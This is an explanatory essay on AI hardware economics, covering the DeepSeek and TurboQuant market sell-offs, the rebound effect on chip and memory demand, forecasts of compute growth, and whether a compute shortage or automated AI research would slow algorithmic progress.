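On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors reacted to the sudden success of DeepSeek's models. They reasoned that if a Chinese company could train a leading model for under $6 million, the industry might need far fewer chips. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*), the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then, according to NBC DFW. Shares in the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 19% during the rout, and TSMC's American-listed shares fell more than 15% (Fortune, 2025).

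The cost figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which had been public for a month. Pre-training took 2.664 million processor-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million.

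The $5.576 million covers only the official training of V3. According to the report, it excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the 2,048 processors, which would come to about $61 million at an illustrative $30,000 each. Nor does it cover R1, the reasoning model whose release a week earlier had brought DeepSeek wide attention. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the cost of training that model is excluded too.

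DeepSeek's saving was still large. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million processor-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, and performed about as well or worse. But Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model that used an unusually large amount of compute for its ability, so the ratio overstates DeepSeek's lead over the most efficient developers.

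Existing formulas would have predicted fairly well how much computing V3's training would take. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) put V3's size and amount of training text into standard scaling equations and got about 2.5 million processor-hours, compared with the reported 2.8 million. Its dollar estimate was only about half of DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumed a lower price for computing. DeepSeek had combined known methods very well, but the relation between compute and model size had not changed.

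### What happened to demand after DeepSeek

Demand for AI hardware rose over the following year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $52.5 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024. It spent $91 billion in 2025 and by July 2026 planned to spend up to $205 billion that year, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*. The credit-rating agency Moody's expected the six largest cloud companies to spend roughly $785 billion in 2026.

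Chip orders rose as well. Nvidia reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended the day before the sell-off and $57 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025. That month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put orders for its current and next generations of AI chips at about $500 billion for 2025 and 2026 combined. Epoch AI estimates that the four large designers' spending on components more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

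Memory prices took longer to respond. People in the industry were still talking about excess HBM six months after the sell-off, but contract prices for ordinary DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

Dollar figures overstate how much more hardware companies installed, because memory became so expensive. TrendForce forecast in August that memory would take nearly half of the large cloud companies' spending in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate that the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year is better evidence that hardware use grew a great deal, since it measures quantity.

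### TurboQuant and the March 2026 sell-off

Google announced TurboQuant, its method for compressing the KV cache, in a blog post on March 24, 2026. The paper by Zandieh and colleagues had been public since the previous year, but investors had not reacted to it. On March 26, Samsung's shares fell 4.71% and SK Hynix's 6.23%, according to Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper. Shares of the Japanese flash maker Kioxia fell almost 6%, according to Quartz. In the United States, Micron was down 7.2% and Sandisk 10.1% during trading that day, according to Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*.

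News reports made the method's gains sound broader than they were. Financial News described it as speeding up AI by as much as eight times with a sixth of the memory. Google's sixfold memory saving applied only to the KV cache, not the model's weights. The eightfold speedup applied to one step, the calculation of attention scores, and was measured for 4-bit numbers against 32-bit ones, rather than against the 8-bit or 16-bit caches that operators normally use. If that step took 20% of the running time (an illustrative share), making it eight times as fast would speed up the whole model by only 21%.

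TurboQuant may not have caused most of the fall. Financial News reported that Intel lost 6.53% and TSMC 6.22% in the same American session, although a smaller cache does not obviously threaten either company. Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, told CNBC that shareholders were probably taking profits after a long rise and that the method had "added to the pressure". The war involving Iran also affected share prices. Micron rose by nearly 12% at one point on April 1, and Financial News' *Memory stocks such as Micron surge* (2026) credits hopes for an end to the war as well as analysts' view that investors had overreacted.

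Memory shares fell further later in the year, without a new compression method to explain the falls. In June, Micron dropped 13% in a day, and Samsung and SK Hynix dropped more than 12%, according to Morningstar's *Micron and Sandisk lead a sharp tech selloff*. In July, Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026) reported another fall after excellent results from Samsung. By the end of that month, South Korea's main share index had triggered an emergency trading halt eight times in 2026. In a market this volatile, a one-day fall of 6% or 7% is weak evidence about future demand for memory.

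Contract prices are a better guide, and they kept rising. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecasts a rise of 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. The low end of that forecast and the lowest figures for the second and third quarters imply that ordinary DRAM would roughly double in price between March and December (1.58 × 1.13 × 1.10 ≈ 2). The higher figures relayed by IT之家 imply that it would triple. MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* reports that revenue across the DRAM industry rose 24.5% in the third quarter, to more than $192.6 billion.

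The price increases did get smaller after March, but compression is an unlikely reason. IT之家 attributes the slowdown to stretched buyers and contract price caps, and names growing KV caches as one of the forces still pushing prices up. TrendForce expects prices to fall in 2028, but its reasons, reported in UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*, don't include more efficient software either. Quartz noted in March that TurboQuant was still a laboratory method without widespread deployment, so it had little chance to affect how much memory anyone bought that spring.

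### When cheaper use leads to more use

Many analysts explained both episodes with the rebound effect, in which a more efficient technology becomes cheaper to use, so people use it more. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total consumption rises. Economists call this outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it in 19th-century Britain's use of coal.

Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips to answer 100 million questions a day, and new software lets each chip answer twice as many.

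| Questions a day after the improvement | Chips needed | Change in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5,000 | −50% |
| 150 million | 7,500 | −25% |
| 200 million | 10,000 | None |
| 300 million | 15,000 | +50% |

In the second row, the rebound cancels half of the saving. Hardware use grows only in the last row, where demand has tripled while efficiency has doubled. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of g, the price of use falls by the same factor, and each 1% fall in price raises use by about ε%, then

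hardware use afterwards / hardware use before = g^(ε − 1)

Hardware use therefore grows if ε, the price elasticity of demand, is greater than 1. The threshold is higher when chips are only part of the cost. If they make up 60% of the price of an answer (an illustrative share), doubling their efficiency lowers the price by only 30%. Demand for answers would still have to double to keep the same number of chips busy, which requires an elasticity of about 1.9.

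Computing use can also grow even if people ask no more questions, because developers may spend the savings on larger models or longer reasoning. They have done so in recent years, when the price of reaching a given test score fell while the cost of running the best model rose. Ray Wang of the research firm SemiAnalysis made this argument about TurboQuant, telling CNBC that more powerful models require better hardware. Kim Dong-won, an analyst at KB Securities, expected cheaper AI to cause an "explosive increase" in demand for memory, according to Financial News. Both are predictions, and neither analyst offered a measurement of how much demand rises when prices fall. Brokers had also been recommending memory shares for some time.

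During a shortage, software that saves memory may not reduce makers' sales, because some customers are already waiting. Suppose buyers want 200 units of memory and makers can supply 100. If software halves the memory needed for the same work, demand falls to 100 and the shortage ends. If use then grows by 50%, buyers want 150 units and the shortage is half its original size. In both cases makers still sell everything they produce, so the effect of the software would appear in prices and waiting times rather than in sales volumes.

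### Spending was already rising

The growth in demand after January 2025 does not prove that efficiency caused the growth. Oracle and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, shortly before the sell-off. About a week after the sell-off, Alphabet announced a budget of $75 billion for 2025, up from $52.5 billion. Companies order chips and plan buildings many months ahead, so most of the year's growth must have come from decisions made before DeepSeek's success.

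Total spending alone cannot show whether efficiency increased or reduced demand, because nobody observed what spending would have been without DeepSeek. Suppose spending rose 70% in a year. If it would have risen 60% without the new methods, efficiency increased demand, but if it would have risen 80%, efficiency reduced demand even though spending still grew.

Better evidence would come from comparing services that cut their prices at different times, or customers who received an efficient model months before others. If use of the cheaper service grew by a larger factor than its efficiency, while use elsewhere followed its earlier trend, that would support the rebound explanation. The two sell-offs support the narrower conclusion that efficiency gains of this size were too small or too slow to reverse the growth in demand, which was at least doubling each year.

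The older cases don't prove that efficiency raised demand either. Leading developers' training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while they also adopted the Chinchilla rule, FlashAttention and 8-bit training. Those methods made each unit of compute more valuable, which gave companies a reason to buy more. But investors' willingness to pay for better models could have produced the same growth without them. Similarly, HBM eased the bandwidth limit of the 2010s, designers built their chips around it, and by 2025 it was the scarcest part.

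### One developer's relief and the industry's

An efficient method can solve one company's computing shortage without changing anyone else's. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but American bans on shipping advanced chips to China. Training on 2,048 restricted processors in under two months therefore eased a shortage that the company could not have solved by spending more.

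DeepSeek used its efficiency gains to train a better model, and it used more computing as well. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and about three times as much for V4-Pro.

The effect on the world's supply depends on how many developers adopt the method. Suppose one company owns 1% of all AI chips and halves the number it needs. That frees 0.5% of the world's stock, equal to about two days of new supply if the stock grows 2.6-fold a year. If every developer did the same, the stock could do twice as much work, equal to nearly nine months of growth. DeepSeek published its methods, which let its rivals use them too and removed much of its advantage over competitors with more chips.

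Memory compression also affects individual operators and the wider market differently. An operator that fits twice as many conversations on each processor can serve more customers immediately, and it gains most when memory is expensive. Memory prices would fall only if enough operators did this to reduce their combined orders, and if new users and longer conversations did not use up the freed memory first.

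## Forecasts of timing, and whether a hardware limit would slow research

Forecasters have predicted when the memory shortage will end and when AI will reach human level, but they have seldom predicted when advances that could get around a computing shortage will arrive. None of the forecasts below gives a date for volume production of high-bandwidth flash, or a probability that someone will find a training method that cuts compute threefold. They are more useful for estimating how fast computing might grow without a breakthrough. Slower growth would make a breakthrough more valuable but might also make one harder to find.

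### What forecasters have predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the published highlights omit the answers, which could show how much weight forecasters give to hardware.

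The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an earlier survey, from late 2025, that did cover hardware. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. Computing would grow faster, because newer chips do more work per watt and AI could take a larger share of the power.

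The closest thing to a forecast of a breakthrough is a small pilot survey that METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI agents, ran with the institute. It covered effective compute, which combines growth in hardware with better methods. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in hardware was unlikely and that improvements after pre-training were the most likely to speed up.

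That is a very demanding threshold. If training compute grew fourfold a year from 2018 to 2024 and methods became 3.5 times as efficient each year, effective compute grew 14-fold a year, or about 7.5 million-fold in six years. Repeating that in two years would require growth of about 2,700-fold a year. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, methods would have to become almost 700 times as efficient each year. A single threefold gain would fall far short, so a low probability on this question is little evidence about the chance of a breakthrough large enough to ease the shortage.

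Machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public wager on whether transformers will still lead on January 1, 2027. The result could depend on whether a hybrid such as Kimi K3 counts as a transformer. The wager covers only model design, so a better optimizer or better training data could save a great deal of compute without affecting who wins.

### How well such forecasts have done

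Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament predicted how quickly methods would improve and spending would grow from 2024 to 2030. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar) compares their answers with the values Epoch AI used in its model. The table converts the efficiency figures from powers of ten.

| | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in spending |
|---|---|---|
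| Superforecasters | 1.2–1.6× | 6–11% |
| Experts | 1.4–1.7× | 6–20% |
| Epoch AI | 1.6–4.5× | 34–91% |

The spending forecasts were much too low. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. These figures cover a company's whole computing budget, but that difference in scope is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites the "very wrong" compute forecasts as one reason to give little weight to the superforecasters' views. The efficiency forecasts are harder to judge. Most estimates from released models are higher than the forecasts, but correcting for differences between laboratories could bring them within the forecasters' range or even below it.

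More recent forecasts of AI performance have also been too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three of the five that GPT-5.2 solved, so the advance was smaller than it appears from the percentages.

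Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy gave a median of 2050. Epoch AI's essay on software progress cites an argument that this was more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated efficiency gains. Misjudging efficiency can therefore shift a forecast as much as misjudging hardware.

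### Why growth in computing might slow

Epoch AI expects computing to grow more slowly as projects get larger. In its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. Investors will instead pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion and see the returns before deciding on the next. Each expansion also takes longer than the one before.

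| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

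Their best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's stock of computing was worth more than $15 billion when they wrote and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 with the longer waits.

The size of the delay is uncertain. In the essay, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds eight months to the wait, but says it could add only four. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years. No slowdown was visible by late 2026. OpenAI's threefold growth in spending exceeded the essay's 2.2-fold rate, although higher memory prices meant that each dollar bought less. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of chips sold has also kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

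*What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts that growth in compute will slow "maybe by around 2029", because either investment or chip factories will reach a limit. It estimates that AI chips already took about 15% of factory capacity in May 2025, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings. Progress in AI might slow two or three years after compute growth does, in 2031 or 2032.

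A limit on the length of training runs could slow growth in training compute sooner. Developers have been making their runs about 1.4 times as long each year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that the largest runs will reach this limit around 2027. Growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

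Training text could also run short. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that a very sparse mixture-of-experts model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, an unfiltered web collection, holds about 240 trillion. Training on the same text five times would reduce the need to 80 trillion unique tokens, but much of Common Crawl is of poor quality.

More efficient training would help with more of these limits than new memory would, because new memory would not speed up power plant construction or reassure investors.

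### What a slowdown would do to progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of what slower growth in compute would do to AI agents. They measure agents by time horizon, the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that an agent completes half the time. This doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model,

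growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)

where γ measures how much a longer time horizon owes to each increase in effective compute. They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The growth rates are logarithmic, which means that half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.

Efficiency comes from research, and they assume that research progress depends on the compute available for experiments:

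growth in efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in experiment compute

Here λ measures how much faster research goes with more compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experiment compute both grow half as fast, both terms in the first equation halve, and so does growth in the time horizon.

This result depends on the second equation. If researchers found better methods at the same pace regardless of compute, only the first term would shrink. The table below compares the possibilities for the earlier example, in which compute grows fourfold and methods improve 3.5-fold each year. In every row but the first, growth in compute falls to twofold a year. The last column converts a one-off threefold gain in efficiency into months of progress at the new rate.

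| What efficiency research depends on | Time horizon doubles every | Value of a one-off threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in compute | 7 months | 5 months |
| Not on compute | 9.5 months | 7 months |
| On compute and staff | 13 months | 9 months |
| On compute alone | 14 months | 10 months |

A breakthrough therefore saves up to twice as much time after the slowdown as before it. But it saves the most time when the slowdown also most hinders the research that might produce it.

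The third row uses Whitfill and colleagues' own check, in which research depends on both compute and researchers. Researchers get two-thirds of the weight, based on values estimated for OpenAI. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, so most of the growth still comes from compute.

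However, those values imply that methods improve only about twofold a year when compute grows fourfold, compared with the paper's own estimate of about 3.5-fold. If the rest of the progress comes from something that doesn't depend on compute, such as text written by paid experts, growth in the time horizon would slow by about a third.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the methods stay nearly the same while compute varies. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, or 95% after an adjustment for how each model divided compute between model size and training text. They call this result consistent with the theory but not decisive. The test covers only two families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from other tests. They assumed the second equation, which matters more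 to the dispute over research, and did not test it.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents that can complete a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that can do so 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued. The delay grows with difficulty because easier milestones arrive before the slowdown begins. The largest models in their data also gained slightly less from extra compute than smaller ones. If that pattern continues, the delay for week-long tasks would grow from two years to seven. OpenAI's plans may have changed since 2025, and the researchers describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

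METR's researchers expected a milder effect. They write in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", but that companies would partly make up for this by investing more in better methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had similarly judged earlier that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully offset slower growth in compute. It expected researchers to turn to methods designed for particular applications, as DeepMind did for protein structures with AlphaFold.

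### The case that research needs scarce compute

People who build large models report that small tests often mislead them. Epoch AI's software essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The reverse can also happen, as it did with the transformer. The essay suggests that training models to reason would have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2 but became very important at the size of GPT-4.

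Developers' spending fits this view. Whitfill and colleagues, using an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 budget, assume that training runs for final models take only about a tenth of research compute and that experiments take most of the rest. A company would have little reason to spend so much on experiments if it could learn as much from small ones. But this spending does not show how much progress a company would lose if its budget were halved, since it would presumably cut the least useful experiments first.

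A shortage could also reduce the computing power available for experiments faster than it reduces the total. Epoch AI expects that a company whose stock of chips grows more slowly can keep expanding its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips. Those chips would have to come from experiments or from serving users.

### The case that small tests are enough

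In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 processors.

The experiments used to develop the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight processors. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do the same arithmetic in a little over a day. The largest gain in the MIT study therefore came from an idea that researchers could test with very little compute, though most of its benefit appeared only at much larger scale.

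A quarter of the innovations needed almost no arithmetic to develop, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and researchers don't have to train a model to check the result. One of these is ZeRO, which divides the contents of training memory among many chips. Its developers did need many chips to test it, with a combined speed of about 50 H100s. A shortage may therefore slow work on saving memory less than work on new ways of learning. For example, researchers can test ways to compress a KV cache on a model that is already trained.

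Barnett also argues that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that need little compute to develop. DeepSeek, working under American export controls, developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. That share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own research. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow rival countries' progress in algorithms much.

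But among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. The rise may not mean that good ideas now require more compute to find, since researchers who have more chips tend to use them. If they do require more, a developer whose compute also grew 2.5-fold a year could test no more ideas each year than the year before.

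### Finding an idea and proving it

Barnett's list covers the compute used to introduce ideas that worked. It leaves out failed attempts, unpublished research at companies with closed models, and many of the later tests at larger scale. It also counts every innovation equally, although a few contribute far more than the rest. Paino's remark is about whether an idea still works in those later tests. The two are compatible if ideas take little compute to find but a lot to confirm.

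Suppose a developer tries 100 ideas, each with 0.01% of the compute for its next full training run. It then tests the best five with 1% each and confirms two of those with 10% each. The three stages use 1%, 5% and 20% of a full run's compute. If a shortage cuts the total from 26% to 13%, the developer can still complete the first two stages, but the remaining 7% isn't enough for even one confirmation. It would have to leave out a promising method or risk an entire training run on it.

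These figures are illustrative, but any developer that tests in stages would make cuts in a similar order. On this reasoning, a shortage would delay the use of new methods in the largest models but would not stop researchers from proposing them. Outside researchers could still publish ideas in the meantime, and a developer with more chips could confirm them.

Neither side has measured how progress changes when researchers lose compute. Researchers could test this directly by giving similar teams different amounts of compute for several months, then trying all the teams' methods in models of the same large size.

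### Whether AI researchers could get around the limit

AI systems that do research could change the balance between ideas and compute. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that fully automating AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at improving it further.

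How much a hardware limit would slow research depends on how far extra researchers can replace experiments. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 100 while experiment compute stays the same. Effective research effort would rise about 22-fold (100^0.67) with the two-thirds weight on researchers that Whitfill and colleagues use in their check. In their main model, they assume that compute alone limits progress, so effort would not rise at all. The AI researchers would also run on AI chips and need memory to generate text, so they would compete with experiments for the same hardware.

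Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on a number that Forethought calls r. If doubling all the research effort so far doubles efficiency, r is 1. If r is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Forethought estimates r at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

Gains that depend on scale could bring r below 1. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that efficiency would have improved only half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve r from 1.2 to 0.6, which the essay says "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Epoch AI's software essay makes the same argument, but adds that many estimates of r assume efficiency improves threefold a year, and a faster rate would raise them. It also notes that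 the limit may be weaker for gains from better data. On balance its author, Ho, thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before looking into the question, but does not rule it out.

Forethought is more confident that a shortage of data would not stop the process, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment. It expects AI researchers to eventually design a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. That method might not ease a chip shortage, because many ways of learning from less data use more compute.

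According to the same essay, AI researchers would have particular trouble working with breakthroughs. AI systems know today's methods from millions of articles and programs that people have written. A new design to replace the transformer would have no such record, so the AI researchers would understand it less well. They could write their own examples, but that would take time and computing. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it.

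There is little public evidence on how much AI has already sped up such research. METR published an independent assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic in November 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, the assessment covers one company and rests on a subjective estimate, and METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the speed-up comes from more efficient training methods, or how much compute the AI researchers needed to find them.
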